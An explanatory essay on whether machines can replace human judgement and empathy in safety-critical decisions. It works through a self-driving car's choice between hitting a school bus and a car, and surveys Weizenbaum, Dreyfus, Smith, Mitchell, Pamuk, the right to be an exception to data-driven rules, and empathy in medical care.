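# Whether machine judgement can replace empathy and a sense of context in safety-critical decisions

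## The question and the example of the empty school bus

Machines now take part in safety-critical decisions, in which an error can kill or seriously injure someone. Driverless taxis carry passengers through city traffic, chatbots advise patients about their symptoms, and software helps armed forces select targets. Until recently people made nearly all such decisions, sometimes badly. Critics of the change argue that people can grasp a situation and see it from another person's side, and that machines cannot. The dispute is partly over whether machines lack these abilities, and partly over whether lacking them would disqualify a machine that made fewer fatal errors than people do.

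Context means facts outside the immediate input that change what the input means or what one should do about it. If a camera shows a school bus, for example, the fact that schools closed for the summer last week is context. Judgement, in the plain sense, is deciding well where no rule settles the case. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith uses the word more strictly, to mean deliberation that is grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action and fitted to the situation. By his standard, a system could decide well for years without exercising judgement. Empathy is sharing some of another person's feeling and imagining the situation from their point of view, while remaining aware that one is not them. Theory of mind is only the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others, and it can come with or without empathy. A swindler, for example, needs to understand what victims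 believe and want, but sharing their feelings would probably make it harder to deceive them.

### Working the numbers

Suppose that an automated car cannot avoid a collision. It can hit a school bus or a car carrying two people, and every occupant of the vehicle it hits has a 0.1 chance of serious injury. A full bus holds 30 children and a driver. Multiplying heads by risk gives the expected number of serious injuries:

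| | Children aboard the bus | Only the driver aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the bus | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| Hit the car | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Hitting the bus is the lesser harm if only the driver is aboard, but it is more than fifteen times worse than hitting the car if the bus is full. If *p* is the probability that the children are aboard, hitting the bus causes 0.1 + 3*p* expected injuries. This is less than the 0.2 expected from hitting the car only when *p* is below one in thirty, so the probability that the children are absent must be more than about 97% for the bus to be the lesser harm. Even at 90%, hitting the bus would cause 0.4 expected injuries, twice as many as hitting the car.

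The equal risk of 0.1 is a simplification. *School Bus Safety*, a US government guide for parents, explains that strong, closely spaced seats with energy-absorbing backs protect children in a crash. If that protection cut the risk to 0.02 for each person on the bus, the required confidence would drop to 70%. The threshold therefore depends heavily on context, such as how buses are built.

An observer could reach 97% confidence that a school bus is empty by combining the time of day, whether the bus is parked in a row of others at a depot, whether its lights are on, and whether any heads show at the windows. Starting from even odds, the combined evidence must be about 32 times more likely if the bus is empty than if it is full. Suppose an observer sees no heads in 95% of empty buses and in 10% of full ones, since dusk and tinted glass can hide small children. Seeing no heads then multiplies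 the odds by 9.5 and raises the observer's confidence to about 90%. If the lights are off on 90% of empty buses and 20% of full ones, seeing them off multiplies the odds by another 4.5, which is enough to pass 97%, but only if the two cues are independent. They may not be, because a loaded bus that has broken down at dusk with a dead battery shows neither lights nor heads. Human observers also rely heavily on time and place, which they can judge without looking at the windows.

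No human driver would do any of this in the half second before a crash. *Could your self-driving car choose to kill you?*, an undated Science Focus magazine article, contrasts the driver's fraction of a second with the hours engineers have in an office to decide how the software will react. The fair comparison is therefore between a person's sense of the scene and what the engineers can put into the car beforehand.

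### Three failings behind the same crash

A self-driving car might hit a loaded school bus because it wrongly classified the bus as empty, or because it did not take into account whether anyone was aboard. These failures may come from quite different parts of the system.

The driving software may have missed the cue because the windows were too dark or too far away for its cameras. Science Focus had warned that such software would not detect whether other vehicles were carrying passengers. Better sensors may remove much of the problem.

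The system may also have registered the cue but been unable to use it. A detector can correctly report that the lamps are off and that forty more yellow buses stand alongside, even if nothing in the software connects those facts with a depot or school hours. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, describes the same gap with a pedestrian: even after a car has classified her correctly, it must still tell whether she is about to step into the road or is merely standing on the pavement. That requires at least a crude theory of mind, which a better camera will not provide.

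The remaining possibility is that the system had the right answer but gave it no weight, or the wrong weight. Goodall shows how easily this happens. A car that minimised the cost of damage would hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, because the helmet makes an expensive brain injury less likely. This would put the more careful rider at greater risk.

The standard model of choice under risk keeps these failings apart. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, sets it out for a car. There are several possible worlds, here one with children on the bus and one without. The car has a credence in each world (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) and a utility for the outcome of each action in each world. It should take the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

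EU(*a*) = Σ credence(world) × utility(outcome of *a* in that world)

Missing or misreading cues makes a car's credences wrong, and indifference makes its utilities wrong. Correcting one doesn't correct the other, so a car that reads every cue correctly can still act on terrible priorities, and a car with decent priorities can still drive into thirty children because it missed a cue.

Engineers can write down the utilities fairly easily. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) simulated a car that steers onto the path of least severity. When the car was empty and travelling at 12 to 20 metres per second, it always drove into a rigid barrier and spared the pedestrians. But the simulation gave the car the number of people involved. On a real road, the car might have a count of its own occupants, but it would have to infer how many other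 people were involved.

Critics and defenders of machine judgement disagree about whether "caring" is anything more than a term in a utility function. A designer can change one number so that a car will accept almost any other harm to avoid hitting a bus carrying passengers. Critics reply that the number reflects the designer's concern and that the car has none. If this difference affects the car's behaviour at all, it should do so in situations the designer did not foresee.

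So far an empty bus has been the safer thing to hit, but a bus at the roadside may look empty because the children have just got out. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, warns that children are more at risk when approaching or leaving a school bus than when riding in it, and that they often cross the street as they get on or off. Suppose a child in front of the bus would have a 0.8 chance of serious injury if the collision pushed the bus forward. A one-in-eight chance that a child is there adds 0.1 to the expected injuries, which cancels the advantage of hitting the bus even if the system is certain that no child is inside. Empty windows are therefore alarming at a bus stop, even though they would be reassuring at a depot. Real robotaxis have also driven past such buses, which can kill a child even when the car isn't forced to choose between two collisions.

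### Why engineers distrust forced choices

The bus example derives from the trolley problem, the philosopher Philippa Foot's thought experiment about a runaway tram that will kill five people unless someone steers it towards one. Many engineers and philosophers think such cases misrepresent driving.

They first point out that such cases are rare. Axios' *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs* (2019) reported no evidence that human drivers face split-second choices between two fatal outcomes with no alternative. Keeling relays a possible explanation from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who argues that a car slow enough to make a meaningful decision is unlikely to be trapped, while one fast enough to be trapped is unlikely to have the control to carry a decision out. In Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already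 Screwed Up* (2016), the Google engineer Andrew Chatham says the answer is almost always to brake hard, because the car has its most certain information about what is directly ahead and can control braking more precisely than swerving.

Trolley-style dilemmas are rare, but cars cover such enormous distances that some will still occur. The false certainty of these dilemmas is a more serious fault. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people around the world whom a driverless car should spare, the car recognised every character and predicted every death with complete certainty. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports that the experiment's designers acknowledged this limitation. Goodall argues that the trolley problem is too simple because it involves one decision with known consequences, while a real car has uncertain information even about its own surroundings.

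*The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018) describes a car's decisions using a model called a partially observable Markov decision process. The car never has complete knowledge of its environment, so it holds a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states the world might be in. It updates that belief after each action and sensor reading. Its policy maps beliefs to actions to maximize reward over time, with later rewards discounted. Seen this way, the bus example starts too late, because a car approaching a bus that it cannot see into has usually had several seconds to slow down or leave more room. Slowing down also gives it a better look. Much then depends on whether the car's stated confidence is accurate and whether it stops or hands over control when unsure. A later section examines these competences.

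Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford, argues in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) that a car should not compare injury counts. He argues that it owes a duty of care to every road user, and that if someone breaches their own duty by running a red light, the car should do everything it physically can to avoid that person without endangering anyone else. Under this rule, the car may not choose to hit either the bus or the other car with two people in it if they had no part in causing the emergency. Gerdes adds that the calculation is impossible in practice, because nobody can know in an instant how others will move or what an impact will do. He concedes that it is fair to ask what the car would do, since it will do something whether or not anyone designed the response.

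Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible but disagree about how much of a car's training data should consist of unavoidable crashes. More crash data might make the car worse at ordinary driving, or even get it into crashes more often. If so, the programmers could rightly leave such crashes out of the data and accept that, in a very narrow range of cases, their car will hit five people where it could have hit one.

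Keeling's defence of trolley cases survives most of these objections because he does not offer the cases as forecasts. Physicists use the ideal gas law to work out how pressure depends on volume, even though no gas is ideal. An idealised collision can likewise show which features of an action matter morally, such as the difference between killing someone and letting them die. The empty bus has a similar but more modest use, which is to isolate the point at which a missing fact reverses the right answer. It does not show how often cars meet such a point. Specialists are also uneasy with cases of this kind, as Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) found in *All things equal* when they presented two no-win crashes to 46 experts who design, deploy or regulate automated vehicles. One thought that saving a school bus of children sounded far better, then hesitated because the car would still be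 killing someone. Another said that sometimes you do not even know how many people are involved.

Ordinary driving constantly raises a milder form of the same difficulty. Goodall thinks ethics enters wherever there is risk, and driving always involves risk. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, add that designers cannot avoid the problem by making the car brake, because every choice of speed and distance moves risk from one road user to another. Their representative survey in Germany found people willing to accept some risk themselves for the benefit of others. A planner can be designed to do the same. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), the car that balanced the risks of all road users reduced overall traffic risk the most, at slightly higher risk to itself.

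Balancing risks still requires understanding the situation. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts to consider a car coming up behind a slower cyclist on a road with solid double yellow lines and an empty opposite lane. The car's passenger will be on time for an important meeting if the car keeps its speed. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about the traffic rule, depending on the circumstances. In *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, Gibea and Uszkai (2026) use Aristotle's word for practical wisdom to mean the ability to make context-dependent driving decisions from experience, and propose this ability as a goal for engineers. In *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*,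 De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021) want regulators to test for something similar, driving common sense, as part of testing on road rules.

### Four views

People who agree on these facts about driving still disagree about what a machine's shortcomings imply. One view is that machines calculate but do not judge, because they have no stake in whether their representations of the world are true. Another is that decisions about people require empathy with them, so a system without it cannot treat a person fairly even when its prediction is good. A third view, opposed to both, is that decisions should be judged by their results, so whoever or whatever causes the least harm should decide. A fourth is that people should keep certain decisions, such as whom to kill in war, however well machines perform.

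## The view that machines calculate but do not judge

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, grew alarmed at the prospect of machine judgement after he saw people confide in ELIZA, a program he wrote in the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) explains that the program scanned each typed sentence for keywords and applied a rule attached to one of them. "Everybody" outranked "I" because people who say "everybody" usually have someone particular in mind, so the program would ask whom they were thinking of. Although ELIZA did little more than this, a woman in the opening scene of Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza* types that she is unhappy and then asks Weizenbaum to leave the room.

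### Deciding and choosing

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum separated deciding from choosing. According to Just Tech's short summary of the book, also titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*, deciding is a computation that can ultimately be programmed, while choosing comes from judgement, which can take in non-mathematical factors such as emotions.

Determinism does not explain the difference between calculation and judgement, because adding a random number to a calculation would not turn it into judgement. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes a passage in which Weizenbaum refuses to call a computer's decision a judgement because it comes from logic alone and could have only one outcome. But he would not have accepted a randomised calculation as judgement either, since he compared computers' legal and psychiatric decisions to sophisticated coin flips. His deeper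 objection was to the grounds for such decisions. He accepted that computers could make them and might sometimes get them right, but only on "bases no human being should be willing to accept".

Weizenbaum (1976) said more about those grounds in *A Response to John McCarthy*, his reply to the AI pioneer's harsh review of the book. He repeated that he saw no way to put a limit on how intelligent a computer could in principle become. But a computer learns about the world differently from a person, and he concluded that its intelligence must always be alien to some human affairs. For example, a judge deciding whether a frightened witness is lying has been frightened herself. A computer might compare the witness with a million transcripts, but in Weizenbaum's view a verdict based on that comparison alone would have the wrong basis even if it was correct.

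It is less clear whether he thought the defect was permanent. He wrote that a computer's grounds are "always and necessarily" unacceptable, but he also argued that we should withhold tasks that demand wisdom because we do not *now* know how to make computers wise. Progress could remedy our present ignorance, but it could not make necessarily unacceptable grounds acceptable. The University of St Andrews lecture slides *What computers shouldn't do* list law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning among the tasks he had in mind.

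He objected to machine psychotherapy mainly because he feared that people who took their troubles to a machine would come to see themselves as objects. He thought many surgeons end up seeing everyone, including themselves, that way after years of cutting and sewing. A long list of successful treatments would not remove this worry. Prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, he told McCarthy, but it harms the patient.

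*Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) condenses the book's argument into two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that it is wrong to treat people as less than whole persons. The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because no language can describe some parts of human experience. The conclusion is that it is wrong to give computers tasks that require empathy or a full understanding of human problems.

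Buchanan, himself an AI researcher, thought the first premise hard to apply because treating people as anonymous is sometimes desirable, as in voting. Driving may be similar, since a pedestrian probably wants a car to avoid her without forming any view of her as a person. Buchanan also observed that the argument, in its extreme form, implies that the worst human decision-makers rank above the best program anyone could ever write. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the philosopher James Moor objected that an outsider with enough information can still be competent. His reply points towards judging decision-makers by their results.

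### The background that nobody wrote down

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave a reason to expect machines to go wrong in particular cases. Moor reports that Dreyfus relied on a careful description of experience, in which people usually recognise a situation as a whole and pick out its essential features, even when it is ambiguous, without being aware of any long analysis. Moor illustrates this with the sentence "Christopher Columbus had global recognition which no computer has ever had". Readers immediately grasp several meanings and know which are puns.

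A programmer has to reproduce this sense of relevance. For the school bus, she might write a rule that unlit lamps suggest an empty bus. The rule needs an exception for a dead battery. That exception matters on a bus route in the afternoon but hardly at all in a depot in August, so it needs its own rule, which will need exceptions in turn. A human driver slows down beside a stationary bus without working through a list of exceptions. Dreyfus thought that people escape this regress because they rely on a background of skills and shared practices, which they acquire by living among others and could never write down in full.

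Moor replied that we may analyse without noticing it, and that computers might be able to carry out whatever process underlies our quick recognition. Later developments have supported Moor more than Dreyfus, who wrongly concluded that further significant progress in artificial intelligence was extremely unlikely. But much of the progress came after researchers stopped trying to write the background down. A neural network that learns from millions of road scenes picks up regularities that nobody listed. Dreyfus may therefore have been right about hand-written rules but wrong about machines in general, and anyone who defends this view today needs an argument that also covers machines that learn.

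### Smith on taking an object to be an object

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, defends this view in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He begins by claiming that the world does not come already divided into objects. Keer (2022), in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, describes how Smith compares the world to a group of islands, whose number depends on how much detail one includes. People divide up the world partly according to their interests, culture and projects, which Smith calls *registering* the world. Early AI researchers skipped this work by giving their programs symbols for ready-made objects. Smith thinks machine learning does much better because it starts with masses of detail, such as the pixels of an image, and finds weak correlations among very many variables. He still denies that it will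 lead to judgement.

Judgement requires a system to take something as an object in the world, not just respond to whatever fits a description. Suppose a user tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in its drive, but a trickster swaps the stick just beforehand. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick. A person could easily make the same mistake, but Smith's point is that the computer cannot comprehend the two cases as different. It has no way to distinguish "what is in the drive" from the particular stick the user meant, and there need be no physical difference for it to detect when it copies the file.

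The example becomes safety-critical if we replace the stick with a patient. Suppose a pump is set to deliver a drug to the patient in bed four, and a porter then moves the patients. An engineer could prevent most such accidents by making the pump scan a barcode on the patient's wristband. But this only gives the pump a better description, "whoever is wearing this barcode", and wristbands can get mixed up too. A nurse who hears about the mix-up understands that the drug was for one particular woman, whatever bed she is in and whatever is on her wrist.

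Smith also requires a system to defer to the world when its representations conflict with the world. In Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, he imagines seeming to see his coffee cup leap two inches into the air. He would not believe it, but would suspect that he had blinked, that someone had jostled his desk or that an earthquake was under way.

Engineers can reproduce part of this. Tracking software commonly predicts where an object should be and discards any reading too far from the prediction. If the software predicts that the cup will stay put, with a standard deviation of half a centimetre, it ignores a two-inch jump because that is about ten standard deviations out. But Smith holds that no model of the world is complete, so a system with judgement must always be ready to revise its categories. The tracker can reject the jump, but it cannot determine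 whether the object was a cup in the first place, or whether half a centimetre is a sensible figure during an earthquake.

He adds that the difference between right and wrong must matter to the system itself. It must be vulnerable to real threats and, in a phrase he takes from the philosopher John Haugeland, "give a damn". In his example, a child left to babysit who allowed a catastrophe might protest, "But I did everything you said!" We leave children with adults because nobody can say in advance everything that matters. A babysitter who cares about the baby will act on a smell of gas even if the parents never mentioned gas.

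This seems the weakest step in the argument. Caring may well be what keeps people alert to dangers that nobody has listed, but Smith needs the stronger claim that nothing else could. A gas detector works better than a human nose without caring about anything, though someone had to foresee the danger of gas. Whether a machine could look out for unforeseen dangers without caring about them is partly an engineering question, so a definition of judgement will not settle it.

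Smith uses the term *reckoning* for what machines do instead of judging. They calculate over representations but have no stake in whether those representations are true of the world. A person can interpret the output as being about a tumour or a pedestrian, but the system does not understand what the output is about. Smith does not restrict judgement to humans in principle, but he saw no existing or proposed approach to AI that would produce it.

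He wrote that he was terrified people would rely on reckoning in situations that require judgement. He also feared they would be so impressed by reckoning that they would come to expect human thought to resemble it. *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment* (Pamuk, 2023) cites his stricter condition that people should use machines without genuine intelligence only if they are prepared to take responsibility for every way of dividing up the world, every inferential step and every piece of data along the way.

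Keer understandably had trouble pinning down what Smith meant by judgement, because Smith uses the word in two senses. Sometimes it means the specific ability to tell an object from a description of it. Elsewhere it means what we find missing when we say that someone lacks judgement, which Smith likens to Aristotle's practical wisdom. Someone can have the first without the second. A jewel thief can distinguish a real necklace from a perfect copy and care intensely about the difference, but this doesn't make him wise. Even a machine that passed the USB test might therefore be unfit to decide on anyone's treatment.

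### Mitchell on language models

Smith's book came out before ChatGPT and similar chatbots. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, a friend of his for more than thirty years, applies his argument to them in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, a talk she gave the year after he died. She says large language models get the world "on a silver platter", because they learn from human writing and the writers have already divided the world into objects and properties. The models can talk about their beliefs and desires, but she thinks they have none, because they have no self for which anything is at stake.

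Mitchell credits reckoning with gold medals in mathematics competitions, complex computer code and predictions of protein structure, but she doubts that it can handle whatever lies outside the training data. She cites a 2021 paper by Deb Raji and others, which retells a children's story in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. After seeing the Carrot Room and a room of things you find on a wall, he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. Mitchell argues that however much data an AI system learns from, there will still be things outside it, and that AI cannot yet deal with them reliably.

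The remark about the silver platter proves less than it may seem to, because a medical student also gets the concept of sepsis from other people's writing, as most of us get most of our concepts. But the student later meets patients and can discover that the textbook was wrong about one of them. The claim about "everything else" is more useful for safety-critical decisions because researchers can test it, and a better model could make it false. It is much harder to think of a result that would show whether anything is at stake for a chatbot.

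### Pamuk's objections

Zeynep Pamuk, a political theorist, finds Smith's standard too demanding even for people. Smith admitted that people often fall short of it and that public debate seemed to be getting worse, but he took some comfort in our noticing this, because it showed that we had not forgotten the standard. Pamuk is not reassured. People's capacity for judgement is a weak reason to keep them in charge unless we also know how often they exercise it, how badly things go when they do not, and whether a machine would do worse. She also points out that definitions of intelligence tend to shift as machines improve. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, people saw great feats of mental arithmetic as a sign of genius, but they began to dismiss calculation as mindless once machines could do it.

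A defender can answer that a standard applies to people even when they fail to meet it. Suppose a doctor discharges a patient without examining her. Colleagues can tell him that he showed poor judgement, and he can see what was wrong and look for other patients he has treated the same way. Engineers can correct a machine too, but usually someone other than the machine has to notice the error. This difference is real, but it does not show that doctors kill fewer patients than machines would, which is the comparison Pamuk asks for.

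Pamuk also objects that Smith never explains how to tell which tasks need judgement. Much of the reasoning that people do at work already resembles reckoning, and a task may start to look like reckoning only after a machine does it well. She finds a possible criterion in the work of the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, that political decisions need judgement and purely technical ones do not. But Coeckelbergh thinks issues with AI are almost always political, so the criterion would do little to sort decisions involving AI, since nearly all of them would need judgement.

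Smith's condition about responsibility might serve as a test instead, so that reckoning would be acceptable wherever someone can vouch for the categories, the data and every step. A program that works out a drug dose from a patient's weight and kidney function could pass. A large neural network would fail, even if it caused a tenth as many deaths as the people it replaced, because nobody can follow each step from its input to its output. A defender could relax the condition and ask people to vouch only for how well the network performs in trials. That would admit many useful systems, but the condition would then depend mostly on results.

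Pamuk's most radical objection is that some moral theories do not need the division. A consequentialist thinks the right action is the one with the best consequences. For a utilitarian, who measures consequences by welfare, finding that action is a maximisation problem, which requires data and computing power but no commitment to the world. People may even be worse at it because they are part of the world and have biases. Pamuk suggests that we may not need AI to be committed to our survival if its reckonings are good enough to ensure it. She concedes that her readiness to weigh costs and benefits in this way may be just the kind of thinking Smith feared.

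The best answer to this is that the expected-utility formula needs a list of possible worlds, which someone or something has to supply. A car can have accurate credences and good utilities and still hit a child who has just got off a school bus, if no world on its list has a child standing there. More data may not help if every example uses the same categories. Smith's argument about registration concerns where the list comes from, which the instruction to maximise does not specify. A consequentialist can accept all this and still reject the division between judgement and reckoning. She will count a missing possibility as one more source of error and ask whether people or machines miss more possibilities.

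### What accident records could show

A machine that lacks judgement will not necessarily fail more often than a person in unfamiliar situations. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) distinguish these two claims in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*. They agree that machines do not understand what their symbols mean. A picture labelled "cat" teaches a machine nothing about what a real cat is, and they doubt that anyone could explain human dignity to a machine. But they think engineers can still design a car to do as little harm as possible.

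Evans and colleagues imagine a coffee machine that serves young men and never old women. The machine has no notion of age or sex, but its behaviour matters to the people in front of it, so its designers have to constrain it. For a car, they would have human experts identify in advance the morally relevant facts in the places where it will drive, such as whether someone is a passenger. The car's program then uses those facts to balance competing claims to safety. Any judging therefore happens before the car leaves the factory, and Smith would expect trouble wherever the experts had left something out.

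Accident records are evidence only about that expectation. A spotless record would not show that a car understood what a pedestrian was, and Weizenbaum had already allowed that computers might reach correct decisions on unacceptable grounds. Nor would a terrible record show that the car lacked this understanding, since human drivers have it and still hit pedestrians.

The overall crash rate is a poor test even of Smith's prediction that machines will fail in unfamiliar situations. Suppose that a car meets something unfamiliar in one kilometre out of a thousand. Suppose also that on ordinary roads, machines have 1 serious crash per 10 million kilometres and people have 3, while in unfamiliar situations machines have 100 over the same distance and people have 10. Overall, machines would then have about 1.1 serious crashes per 10 million kilometres, and people about 3.0. Machines would be nearly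 three times as safe overall, despite being ten times as dangerous in unfamiliar situations. Smith's prediction would be right, but a consequentialist would still let the machines drive because they would have fewer serious crashes in total.

Investigators would need to decide what counts as unfamiliar before looking at the crashes, perhaps by checking how rarely a situation occurs in the training data. Otherwise a defender of the view could call any scene unfamiliar once a car had crashed in it. Investigators would also need to know why each crash happened. If low sun blinded a car's cameras at an unusual junction, the crash would not be evidence about judgement. Smith's view would gain support only from crashes in which the sensors recorded everything that mattered but the software had no category for it.

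## The view that judging people requires empathy

Some critics argue that a system could have every category it needs and still misjudge a person, because it judges her by what similar people have done. They think a fair judge has to try to see the case from her side, and that machines cannot do this. They worry less about objects missing from the system's categories than about reasons for her actions that nobody recorded.

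### A lookout sentenced to death

In June 1974, four men robbed a convenience store in North Carolina, and one of them shot the cashier dead. James Woodson had stayed in the car as a lookout, with a rifle. He had been drinking heavily that day, and another of the robbers had hit him in the face and threatened to kill him to make him come along. A third man, who had gone into the store, pleaded guilty to lesser offences and got 20 to 30 years. Woodson insisted that he had acted under threat and refused to plead guilty. He was convicted of first-degree murder, for which state law required the death penalty.

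In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to set aside a mandatory death sentence. Three of them wrote that such a sentence leaves no room for "compassionate or mitigating factors stemming from the diverse frailties of humankind". The other two agreed only with the result because they thought the death penalty unconstitutional in every case. The three objected that the law had prevented anyone from considering whether Woodson deserved to die for his part in the robbery, a question they did not decide themselves. They limited their reasoning to the death penalty because of its finality, and called individual sentencing for lesser punishments mostly a matter of enlightened policy. Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, complained that the ruling would spare a man in North Carolina while an identical man, convicted on identical evidence, could still be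 executed in Texas.

Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, extend the idea from statutes to rules that computers derive from data. A highly accurate rule works well on average but may not suit the person it is about to harm. They propose that everyone has a right to be an exception. This right would require a decision-maker to take care to rule out that a person's case is different before applying the rule, and to take more care when the possible harm is greater. They base the right on a form of dignity that requires respect for what is particular about each person.

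Their test has three parts. *Individualization* is how much information about the person the rule uses. *Uncertainty* is what remains unknown, including what nobody could know yet. *Harm* determines how much uncertainty is tolerable. They imagine an official who must decide at a child's birth whether to imprison the child for life, based on a prediction that the child will commit murder. Even a rule that used every fact available at birth could not justify imprisonment, because too much of the child's life is still undetermined.

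Cen and Raghavan give no formula for the threshold, but expected harm suggests one. Suppose that applying the rule to someone who is an exception does harm *H*, and that sparing someone whom the rule fits does harm *h*. Applying the rule is the less harmful choice only if the probability that this person is an exception is below

*h* / (*H* + *h*)

If *H* is 99 times *h*, the probability of error must be below 1%. A rule that errs in 5% of cases does not meet that standard unless something about this person makes an error much less likely for her.

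A thorough official who admitted uncertainty and was slow to do harm could honour the right to be an exception without sharing anyone's feelings. *Empathy and the Right to Be an Exception* (Kidder, D'Cruz and Varshney, 2024) claims that empathy nonetheless has a special role in honouring it.

### Coplan's three conditions

Kidder and colleagues take their definition of empathy from the philosopher Amy Coplan. In *Understanding Empathy* (2011), she holds that empathy involves thought as well as feeling and has three conditions.

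*Affective matching* is sharing some of what another person feels, as when someone tears up on seeing a stranger cry. By itself this is only emotional contagion, because the observer may not know why the stranger is upset.

*Other-oriented perspective taking* is imagining being another person in their situation, with their history. Suppose a surgeon who loves hill-walking has to tell a patient that she will lose a foot. If he thinks of how he would miss the hills, he has only imagined himself in her place, which Coplan calls "pseudo-empathy" in *Will the Real Empathy Please Stand Up?* (2011). The patient may never have climbed a hill, and may be thinking about the three flights of stairs to her flat.

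*Self-other differentiation* means keeping one's own identity and commitments while empathizing with someone else. A nurse may feel some of a patient's panic before an operation, but she remembers that the panic is the patient's and that the operation is still a good idea.

If empathy is required for judging people, a narrow definition of it could exclude capable people. Bollen (2023), in *Towards a Clear and Fair Conceptualization of Empathy*, argues that researchers have made narrow assumptions about how people show their feelings, and so have reserved the concept for people who seem neurotypical. An autistic doctor who understands her patients well might fail a test that looks for the usual signs of empathy. Critics who want to disqualify machines for lacking empathy would have to explain why the same standard does not disqualify her.

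### Three ways to understand a refusal

Kidder and colleagues distinguish three ways of working out what someone thinks and will do. *Correlational prediction* is based on how similar people behaved. *Theory-based assessment* applies general psychological laws about how beliefs, desires and emotions cause actions. *Empathy* uses the judge's own mind to simulate that particular person's.

Suppose a 63-year-old woman arrives at a hospital in the evening with a heart attack. Doctors want to open the blocked artery at once because she may die if they don't. She refuses and asks for her coat. Her record shows depression, two missed cardiology appointments and an earlier discharge against medical advice, but not that she looks after an adult son who cannot feed himself. She has always hidden this because she is afraid that the authorities would take him away.

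A correlational system compares her with earlier patients. Imagine that of 1,000 similar refusals on file, 600 came from fear of the procedure, 300 from depression, 80 from distrust of the hospital and 20 from worry about someone at home. The system guesses fear and suggests that someone reassure her about the procedure, which is sensible for most such patients but useless for her. Having more patients on file would not help much, because nothing in her record distinguishes her from patients who fear the procedure. Cen and Raghavan call this partial observability. The rule cannot distinguish between two kinds of people, so it treats the rarer kind like the more common one. Her record may also give an unfair impression of her. Her missed appointments look like carelessness, but she missed them because she could not leave her son.

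The theory-based method starts from causes. Someone who wants to live, and who believes that a procedure will save her, will normally accept it unless she wants something else more. If she refuses even though she understands the danger and shows no wish to die, she probably has a competing desire. This helps because it gives a reason to look beyond fear and depression. But the method does not identify that desire, and Kidder and colleagues object that anyone using it still fits her into a general theory without asking whether she might be an exception.

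A doctor using empathy sits down with the patient and picks up some of her agitation, though it never persuades him that she ought to leave. He notices that her agitation hardly changes when he mentions death but rises sharply when he says that she would stay for two nights. He tries to imagine the evening as she sees it, and asks who is waiting for her at home. After she tells him, the hospital finds a carer for the night, and she agrees to the procedure.

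Kidder and colleagues think that only this third method looks for what makes a case different, because the other two look for what it has in common with others. That seems too strong. A form with the question "Does anyone depend on you at home?" would have revealed the son without any need for empathy, if she had answered honestly. The theory-based method might have led to the same question. Empathy had an advantage here because it led the doctor to ask a question that nobody had put on a form, and perhaps because she was willing to answer him.

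Her reason might also have been one that no carer could remove, such as a religious objection to the treatment. Learning this would probably not have saved her life, but it would have given the hospital grounds to respect a decision that, from the record alone, seemed to result from depression.

Kidder and colleagues argue that people do best by combining all three methods, and they do not rank them. They warn that empathy can make a judge excuse too much. The psychologist Paul Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight that favours people like ourselves. Kidder and colleagues reply that a judge needs a spotlight when assessing only one person.

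### Whether patients would tell a machine

In medicine, the argument depends heavily on patients' willingness to talk. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argue that a clinician's empathy brings out information that patients would otherwise withhold. They cite studies in which patients at first only hinted at what troubled them. A patient might say with great anxiety that "my headache just kept coming back", and go on only after sensing that the doctor understood its importance. Such details can change a diagnosis. For example, a patient who became exhausted, could not work and then grew depressed may have a different illness from one whose gloomy thoughts each morning left her exhausted.

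They argue that empathy also helps patients follow medical advice and cope with a diagnosis. Patients fail to follow about half of all medical recommendations, and those who trust their doctor are more likely to follow them. A major source of that trust is the patient's sense that the doctor is really worried when there is something to worry about. Cancer patients who felt their doctor empathised with them while discussing the diagnosis also coped better afterwards and sought treatment and support more actively.

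The authors then argue that AI cannot have this kind of empathy even in principle, however much computing power it has. In their view, people do not learn what someone feels by observing outward signs and matching them to their own inner states. This follows Wittgenstein, who pointed out that nobody works out that he himself is sad from the way his head is hanging. Empathy begins when the clinician's own emotions resonate with the patient's, which directs the clinician's attention to whatever matters most to the patient. An AI system can only represent a hypothetical patient and apply the result to a real one by some rule of inference. It also has no intention to help, so even its good results would be accidental.

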